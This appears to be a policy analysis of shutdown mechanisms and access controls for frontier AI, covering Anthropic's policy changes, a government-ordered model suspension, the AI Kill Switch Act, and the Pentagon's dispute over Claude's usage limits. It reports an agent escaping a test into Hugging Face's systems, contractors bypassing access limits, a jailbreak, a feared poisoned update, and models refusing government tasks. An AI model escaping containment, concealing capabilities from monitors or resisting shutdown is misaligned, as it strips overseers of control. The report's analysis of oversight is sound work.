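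This is an open exemption, one of the five ways a control can lose force. Anthropic (2026) calls it "a minor revision" on its website, but anyone could read the footnote and object to it, as people could object to the US Navy's exemption from coded locks. However, the Navy needed the consent of a civilian government, while changes to Anthropic's policy need the approval of the company's own board, which must consult an outside trust.

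The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends much stricter treatment of insiders across the industry. Under this recommendation, a laboratory whose model can automate AI research should be able to argue that even a malicious insider with the highest access could not do catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems, which might expose a dishonest researcher but would not stop one.

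### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Under another footnote in the May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another laboratory reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

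The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, had a similar clause. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's footnote did not require safeguards stronger than the rival's, although that would be a low minimum if the rival was careless.

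Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite withdrew a commitment to pause and reversed the default on safeguards. The old policy required the safeguards unless a rival's conduct released the company from them. The new one requires the stricter, industry-wide safeguards only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models have strong safeguards themselves. In either case, Anthropic would delay its own work if necessary.

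In the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what rivals do. It recommends that the industry move to something like RAND's level 4, but will not promise to reach that level alone. One reason it gives is that the highest levels of security cannot be reached without help from national security agencies.

The recommendation also depends on when a model counts as dangerous enough. Until May 2026, one trigger was a model that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups to make new biological or chemical weapons. The trigger is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic says that its models may already give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition, though they might have met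 the old one. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it is concerned about.

These clauses rest on a reasonable argument. If attackers can steal an equally good model from a careless rival, guarding one's own prevents less harm but costs just as much. But every laboratory can say this about the others, and each judges for itself whether the condition has been met. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "They decide what is a good argument", a similar complaint about Anthropic's promise to argue that its models are safe.

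### What the controls cost researchers

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 300 researchers each request access to the weights twice a day. If each request takes 10 minutes of the researcher's time and 2 minutes of the approver's, the laboratory loses 120 hours a day, or the work of fifteen people. A rival that skipped the approvals would not lose that time. Anthropic concedes the general point in its 2026 policy, writing that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

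The obvious remedy is to let researchers work without direct access to the weights. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to give them convenient tools for this and to end standing access. It also has Claude help review routine code changes so that the extra checks do not slow its engineers much. The US Navy similarly insisted that its submarine lock cause no delay. RAND's highest security level is meant to protect against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to spell out what that level would require, still calls for "productivity-optimised" standards.

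There is little public evidence on how much time the controls take, but better evidence that people stop paying attention to approvals. When Anthropic's employees use Claude to write and run code, the software usually asks them to check any command they have not cleared in advance. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic admitted that these checks appeared weak. Almost every command was harmless, so users had become less cautious, and most let code changes and simple commands through automatically. A request for the weights is more serious and comes with a written reason. Still, someone who has approved hundreds of honest requests is in much the same position as the German machine operators who had gone years without an accident.

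In the 2025 report, Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some must have existed when the standard took effect. It did not say how many there were or who they were for. Organisations commonly grant exceptions while introducing new rules, and the phrase does not show that researchers were resisting the controls. The speaker in *Security* said some laboratories' weights are still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but named no company and expected the practice to fade.

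Tight control of the weights does not protect the ideas behind them. A later RAND report points out that a laboratory can gather its weights in one place, while its research methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Restricting access to those methods would hinder research far more, because researchers learn by talking to each other. Anthropic has begun to restrict a little of what its staff can see. Until July 2026 it promised to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees the complete version to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minor cuts. This protects secrets, but fewer people inside the company can check whether its account of the risks is right.

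### Contractors and the missing filters

There is very little public evidence that staff or contractors have bypassed a limit on access to the weights themselves. A laboratory would have reasons to keep such an incident quiet, but a lack of reports is not evidence that one happened. The documented failures of 2025 and 2026 involved people using a model on the company's own systems.

Anthropic pays outside firms for workers who talk with its models and judge the answers, and it uses this work in training. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. The outside firms had vetted the workers, often without screening that would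 have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker.

Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the actual danger. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on a model's judgement of which conversations staff should read.

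For those 50,000 people, the filters were installed but inactive. Nothing suggests that anyone turned them off to save time or please the contractors, so this is evidence of carelessness rather than resistance. It also shows that a control can stay off for a long time when the logs are off too. The filters were still inactive when Anthropic published its assessment in February 2026, and the company has since admitted that the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The people in charge believed a safeguard was working when it was not, as Robert McNamara did with the Minuteman locks. Anthropic now considers it more likely that it has similar undiscovered problems.

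A second incident came closer to deliberate evasion. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an external tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of its most capable models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same breach, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Anthropic could do so because the model was still on its own computers, but it could not have shut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

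## Laws and products for shutting AI systems down

A company can shut an AI system down only if it controls the computers the system runs on, as Anthropic did when it cut off its contractors.

A model in public use is the simplest to shut down. The company can stop inference (running the trained model to produce answers) or close customers' accounts. A laboratory can also stop a training run, but no customer would notice, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the run has stopped. Copies of the weights held by others would keep running until each holder stopped its own, unless governments one day had off-switches in the chips.

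The order to stop an AI system could come from a government, the company's managers, or a customer's employee watching it work. Each would lose something different if the system stopped.

### A shutdown by export order

The US government forced the shutdown of two leading models in June 2026, although it had no law written for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported shortly after midnight that Anthropic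 had disabled them.

Officials worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep Fable's users from its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

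Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought was wrong. But it had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and Anthropic announced the return of Fable on 30 June. It also promised to give the authorities its future models for testing before release.

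The episode is the best public evidence that a company can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. It is weaker evidence of how a shutdown would go in an emergency. Nothing suggests that the models resisted, seven hours would be a long time if a model were doing damage, and customers who needed a substitute could still use Anthropic's other models. The order also concerned access, so it did not test whether anyone could halt a training run.

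### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government its own power to shut down AI systems. They complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down, but the Act does not list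 the ability to stop training runs.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
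- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The first item covers more than sabotage by the AI. An employee who blocked a lawful shutdown to keep a service running would apparently also cause a covered incident, so the bill at least accounts for resistance by operators.

After consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, Homeland Security could order a response proportionate to the incident, from slowing the system to shutting it down. The company would have to preserve the system's weights, even in a shutdown. It could ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking Homeland Security to reconsider would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating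 the emergency provisions.

Homeland Security could use this power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, described it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill's text is narrower. It refers to credible risk in describing the kinds of technical capability the department is to consider requiring, but not as grounds for an emergency order.

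The money thresholds can also exclude systems for reasons unrelated to safety. If the price of computing fell by a quarter, a system that cost $120 million to develop would cost $90 million and might no longer be covered by the law. And if the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model cannot qualify in its first calendar year because it earned nothing the year before. The department could correct both problems in the annual update of the definitions that the bill requires.

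### The incidents behind the bill

The sponsors wrote that their bill addressed the June shutdown and a recent breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It isn't clear that the bill would have applied to either incident.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults.

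The exemption is useful because companies would have a reason to test less if any alarming result could lead to a federal shutdown order. But when an agent escapes into another company's computers, the incident is more than a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exemption ended when the agent got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the wording fits the case so badly. Limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would keep most of its benefit.

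The June case fits the bill's terms no better. When a user tricks a model into helping with hacking, the model is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. Under the bill as written, a government with the same worry about Fable 5 would probably have had to use export law again.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He also wanted federal AI rules to allow stricter state laws. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new obligations on audits and incident reports, at least as introduced. This disagreement could delay both bills.

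### California's bill and the European stop button

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the finished model and all modified versions under the developer's control.

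SB 1047 therefore covered training, which the federal bill leaves out. It also required a written protocol describing when the developer would shut the model down, senior staff responsible for carrying it out, and a yearly outside audit. But it left the shutdown decision to the developer and created no emergency power like Homeland Security's.

Neither bill's shutdown duty covers copies that other people hold. While SB 1047 was before the legislature, a Meta executive warned in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models". A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so a duty to shut down every copy would in effect have forbidden publication. The final text avoided this by covering only copies the developer controls, but published copies could keep running.

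Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message does not mention the shutdown requirement (Newsom, 2024). He objected that a threshold based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the rules should depend on where people use a system. The federal bill also has a cost threshold, and it adds a revenue test, which does not measure danger either.

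The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what Newsom wanted, because its duties depend mainly on how a system is used. Systems count as high-risk if, for example, employers use them in hiring or banks use them to assess credit. The human-oversight provision, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. This matters for software that carries out tasks, since a program that stops halfway through a series of payments may leave the accounts in disorder.

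The European button stops one system in one workplace. A hospital could halt its own diagnostic tool, but the underlying model would keep running for everyone else. The person most likely to press the button works for the organisation using the system, which depends on the service but earns nothing from selling the model.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the EU's member governments gave final approval to a delay in June. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The governments said it would make the rules simpler and more certain.

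### Voluntary versions

In September 2026 Nvidia announced Sentry, a monitor for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It works with a second product, OpenShell, which gives an agent access only to the files, networks and tools that the customer's policy permits (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Sentry monitors the agent from a separate processor. Nvidia says that if the agent tries to exceed these limits, Sentry can isolate and stop it within milliseconds.

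A year earlier, Nvidia had said that its chips should never have kill switches. Sentry is consistent with that position because the customer sets the rules and no government or supplier can use it to stop the customer's machines. Microsoft, Hugging Face and JPMorganChase are among the companies supporting Nvidia's platform. Like the armed services that accepted locks whose codes they held, these companies have little reason to object to a switch they control.

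Sentry also avoids some of the delay caused by human reluctance, since nobody has to decide to trigger it. But its protection depends on the policy. An agent can do harm without leaving its permitted area, and a customer annoyed by interruptions can widen that area until the monitor rarely stops anything. German factory workers did much the same with their machine guards.

Microsoft has tried to make its models easier to stop. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, set up a team to build "subordinate, controllable" systems. Later, in September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown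 and to fail at its task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. If the code works, a model will obey a stop command, but someone at the company will still have to give it.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A company's promise to pause training is a shutdown mechanism that its own managers control. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy that month, dropping this unilateral commitment and leaving only conditional promises to delay.

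Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn commitment.

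The critics have a strong point about timing. A promise to pause is easy to keep until a company has a dangerous model and a rival close behind, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep it under those conditions. But the argument about competitors also has some merit. If three laboratories are about to build the same thing, a pause by one may delay it by only a few weeks.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it objected that the government was recalling its model for something other companies' models could also do. In both cases, its reasoning supports a rule that stops every company at once. The AI Kill Switch Act would not provide one, since each order would go to the company where the incident happened.

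### Why an operator would hesitate

Most of the harm from a shutdown is immediate and easy to see. The company loses revenue and its customers' services fail. After the June order, *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, advised readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Customers who take that advice will suffer less from the next shutdown, which makes shutting down safer, but they will also find it easier to leave the company. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that June, and Kahn thought the order might deter investors.

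Suppose a duty manager gets a warning that a model may be out of control. In this example, which uses invented figures, shutting the model down would cost the company $100 million and its customers another $100 million. If the warning is real and the model keeps running, it will cause $20 billion in harm, of which the company will bear $2 billion.

If a shutdown costs society $200 million and would prevent a $20 billion disaster, it is worthwhile for society when the chance that the warning is real exceeds 1%. If the same shutdown costs the company $100 million and would prevent a $2 billion loss, it is worthwhile for the company only when the chance exceeds 5%. Between 1% and 5%, the company does best by leaving the model on, even though society would be better off if the company shut it down.

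The manager's own position is even worse. If 2% of such warnings are real, a manager who stops the model every time will be wrong 49 times out of 50, and those mistakes will cost the company $4.9 billion. The other shutdown will prevent a disaster, but because nobody will see the disaster, it may look like another false alarm.

Companies would have little reason to shut down a model before the government ordered them to, because the fines apply only to disobeying an order. The fines may also be too small. A company that earned $50 billion a year from a model would lose about $137 million in revenue for each day the model was off, nearly seven times the maximum daily fine. Most companies would probably still obey an order, because the government could also go to court and open defiance would cost them far more than the fine.

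The government can be too quick to order a shutdown, because it loses little from one. Some observers saw the June order as an attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the motive was "lawfare" or extreme caution about security. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order, which should discourage careless use, but it would not compensate a company for a mistaken shutdown.

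### Showing that a switch works

A company can have a shutdown mechanism for years without knowing whether it works. Anthropic's filters for its contractors were off for nearly a year before the company noticed. The simplest test is a drill in which staff stop a running system, preferably without warning, and measure how long it takes.

Drills can be cheap. For the same $50 billion company, a ten-minute stop would cost about $10,000 in revenue if it affected one customer in a hundred, and just under $1 million if it affected everyone. The smaller drill would show whether the commands work, and the larger one would also show which hospitals, banks or other services fail without the model.

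None of the three legal texts requires a drill or sets a time limit in minutes or hours.

| Proposal | Who could order the stop | Trial shutdown | Time to stop | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Not required | No fixed limit | None specified |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Not required, though outsiders would audit compliance yearly | "Promptly" | Senior staff responsible for the safety protocol |
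| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | Not required by the article | No fixed limit | People assigned to oversight |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to verify a shutdown after ordering one, when it would be too late to prevent the damage from a broken switch. The department would also publish shutdown standards, but companies could ignore them. The bill would excuse a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. That is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it could also excuse a switch that fails in an emergency, which is the failure the law is meant to prevent. The department might be able to require drills when it writes the detailed rules, and limiting the 30-day allowance to faults found in testing would give companies a reason to hold them.

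Nvidia reports how long Sentry takes to stop an agent, but the figure is the company's own and covers only the last step, after the agent has tried to cross a boundary. In an incident that the boundaries don't detect, most of the delay would come earlier, while people noticed the problem and argued about what to do.

Giving a named person the authority to shut a system down would shorten the argument over whether to do it. Microsoft's chief executive argues in The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. For that to work at night, the person on duty must be able to act without waking the chief executive, and must know that a false alarm will not end their career. This would predelegate the authority to stop a system, instead of the authority to use it. A mistaken stop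 can still be costly, but the company can usually turn the model back on.

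## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic, the supplier, was trying to limit the department, the operator. Officials told a court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but they never produced evidence that the company could.

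### The two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

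Claude Gov had looser terms than the public version. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as Judge Rita Lin recorded in the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

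In autumn 2025 officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If he refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for foreign spies, terrorists and other saboteurs. Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

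Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for this ban. On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations under different statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here". On 5 March the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

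### Three kinds of control

The two sides were arguing about three different ways in which a supplier might control a military customer.

| Control | Effect on the military user | What the court record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Make a prohibited use a breach of contract, without blocking it | Terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline a task, whatever the contract allows | Restrictions built into Claude had stopped some government tasks |
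| Remote access to a deployed model | Would let Anthropic change the model or stop it | No evidence that Anthropic had such access |

Lin called the terms for military users "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. If an officer used Claude for prohibited surveillance, the contract would not stop the software from running. Anthropic would have to find out about the violation before it could object, sue or refuse to supply its next model.

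A trained refusal does block the task. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, and the resulting habits are part of the weights, so every copy of the model has them. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington, states that built-in restrictions had stopped tasks requested by government users "on more than one occasion". In one known case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

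The commercial version also has safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

A trained refusal is in one way stricter than a permissive action link, because no higher authority can send a code to release it. A commander who met an unexpected refusal in an emergency could not lift it by getting permission from Anthropic.

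According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the contract's limits. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". That requirement recalls General Lemnitzer's fear in 1962 that weapons would fail in war because a code had not arrived. Unlike a locked weapon, however, Claude would still work if nobody at Anthropic answered the phone. The officer would have to choose between breaking the contract and giving up that use of Claude, which could be a serious problem during an operation.

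### The alleged off-switch

In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two weeks later he told Lin's court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, replied in a sworn declaration that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. Other companies operate the classified computers. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

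Ramasamy had an obvious interest in saying this, but S&P Global reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute it at a hearing on 24 March. The lawyer conceded that he had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, and said an audit was under way. Lin asked why "someone questioning the way things work" would be suspected of planning to build in a kill switch. By August the department had not claimed that the audit had found anything.

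The department then changed its argument. In his second declaration, dated the day of the hearing, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, the department warned that the company might "poison" a future model, and in one it stated that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

A malicious update is a more plausible danger than a remote switch, since tests might miss a carefully hidden change. But any AI supplier could ship one. According to the district court's August ruling, the department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

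The evidence therefore strongly suggests that the copies of Claude on the department's systems had no remote off-switch. Anthropic can, however, cut off access to its ordinary commercial service, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A military that relied on that service would have good reason to worry about losing access, much as Chinese buyers worried that Nvidia's chips might contain an off-switch under foreign control.

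### The argument for all lawful uses

The department's main principle is that the law and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company has no right to add its own prohibitions. That principle does not depend on a kill switch. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael complained to reporters about a company that would sell AI to the department but not let it do "Department of War things".

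There is also the practical argument that "mass surveillance" is not clearly defined, so officers might have to decide in the middle of an operation whether a task counted. If ten suppliers each had their own list of prohibited uses, a commander would have to check a plan against all ten.

The department could point to one incident. During active military operations, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. But the D.C. Circuit wrote that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the department's side, criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential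 supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Trained refusals make this argument stronger, because the company that wrote the contract also trains the model. The department said Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model to fit Anthropic's moral views, regardless of the contract. This fear would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the department's terms, so Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by signing.

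### The argument for a supplier's limits

Anthropic's case rested partly on reliability. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told officials in January that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer is often the first to know what its product is unfit for. The department could reply that it tests the models too and that the risk is its to accept. A limit based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough.

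Anthropic also objected to surveillance even where the AI worked well. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a lawful use is not necessarily acceptable. This argument is more open to the complaint that nobody elected Amodei. But it also shows the weakness of "all lawful uses", since the law may be out of date and the government that wants to use the model is also the first to interpret the law, often in secret.

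Finally, Anthropic argued that a supplier may set terms and a customer may go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, which makes the talk of a veto less convincing. The department would have a better case if only one company made a model good enough for the work, or if all such companies set the same limits.

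Both sides agreed that the department could simply stop using Claude. The lawsuits were about the measures it took beyond that.

### Claude in the Maven targeting system

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's Maven targeting system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

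In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. That is easy to believe, because the department runs Claude on classified computers, partly through another contractor's software, and Anthropic cannot see what the department asks it.

Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. If so, the strike was not the fully autonomous warfare that the terms prohibited. But Anthropic could not check how carefully anyone reviewed a target. A rate of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, would not show how long people spent on each target, because many people can work at once and may have prepared targets well in advance.

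A supplier in this position depends on what its customer, a contractor or a journalist chooses to tell it about how its model is being used. Asking a vendor about an operation is one of the few ways it could find out. The department cited the Anthropic executive's question as evidence of hostility, though the court record does not establish why the executive asked it.

### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because different courts review the two designations. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations. Some lawyers thought the other designation remained in force, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm"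 to one company against interference with military procurement during a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under the statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The difference is partly due to the wording of the statutes. The statute before Lin covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system, and she could not see how openly insisting on contract terms made Anthropic a saboteur. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, which is easier to apply to an American company that trains its model to refuse some tasks.

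The courts also disagreed about the motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, while Lin thought officials wanted to punish its public criticism. Anthropic refused the term and published its reasons on the same day, so the timing fits both views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, since he made the threat conditional on the contract. But Michael's memorandum supports Lin, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk. Michael's friendly email two days later is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, as are news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

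At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the department stressed that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one called it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability were sufficient grounds for exclusion, the department could exclude almost any AI model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

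On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, there was no public sign that the court had decided whether to rehear the case. Lin's ruling against one designation still stood, but the other designation still allowed the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems.

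## How far the nuclear record carries over to AI

The nuclear cases all differed from the Pentagon's dispute with its supplier. The officers who disliked coded locks served under the presidents and defense secretaries who ordered the locks, and a president who cared enough could overrule the officers.

| Case | Who ordered the control | Who operated the system | Main objection | How the control lost force | What changed the outcome |
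|---|---|---|---|---|---|
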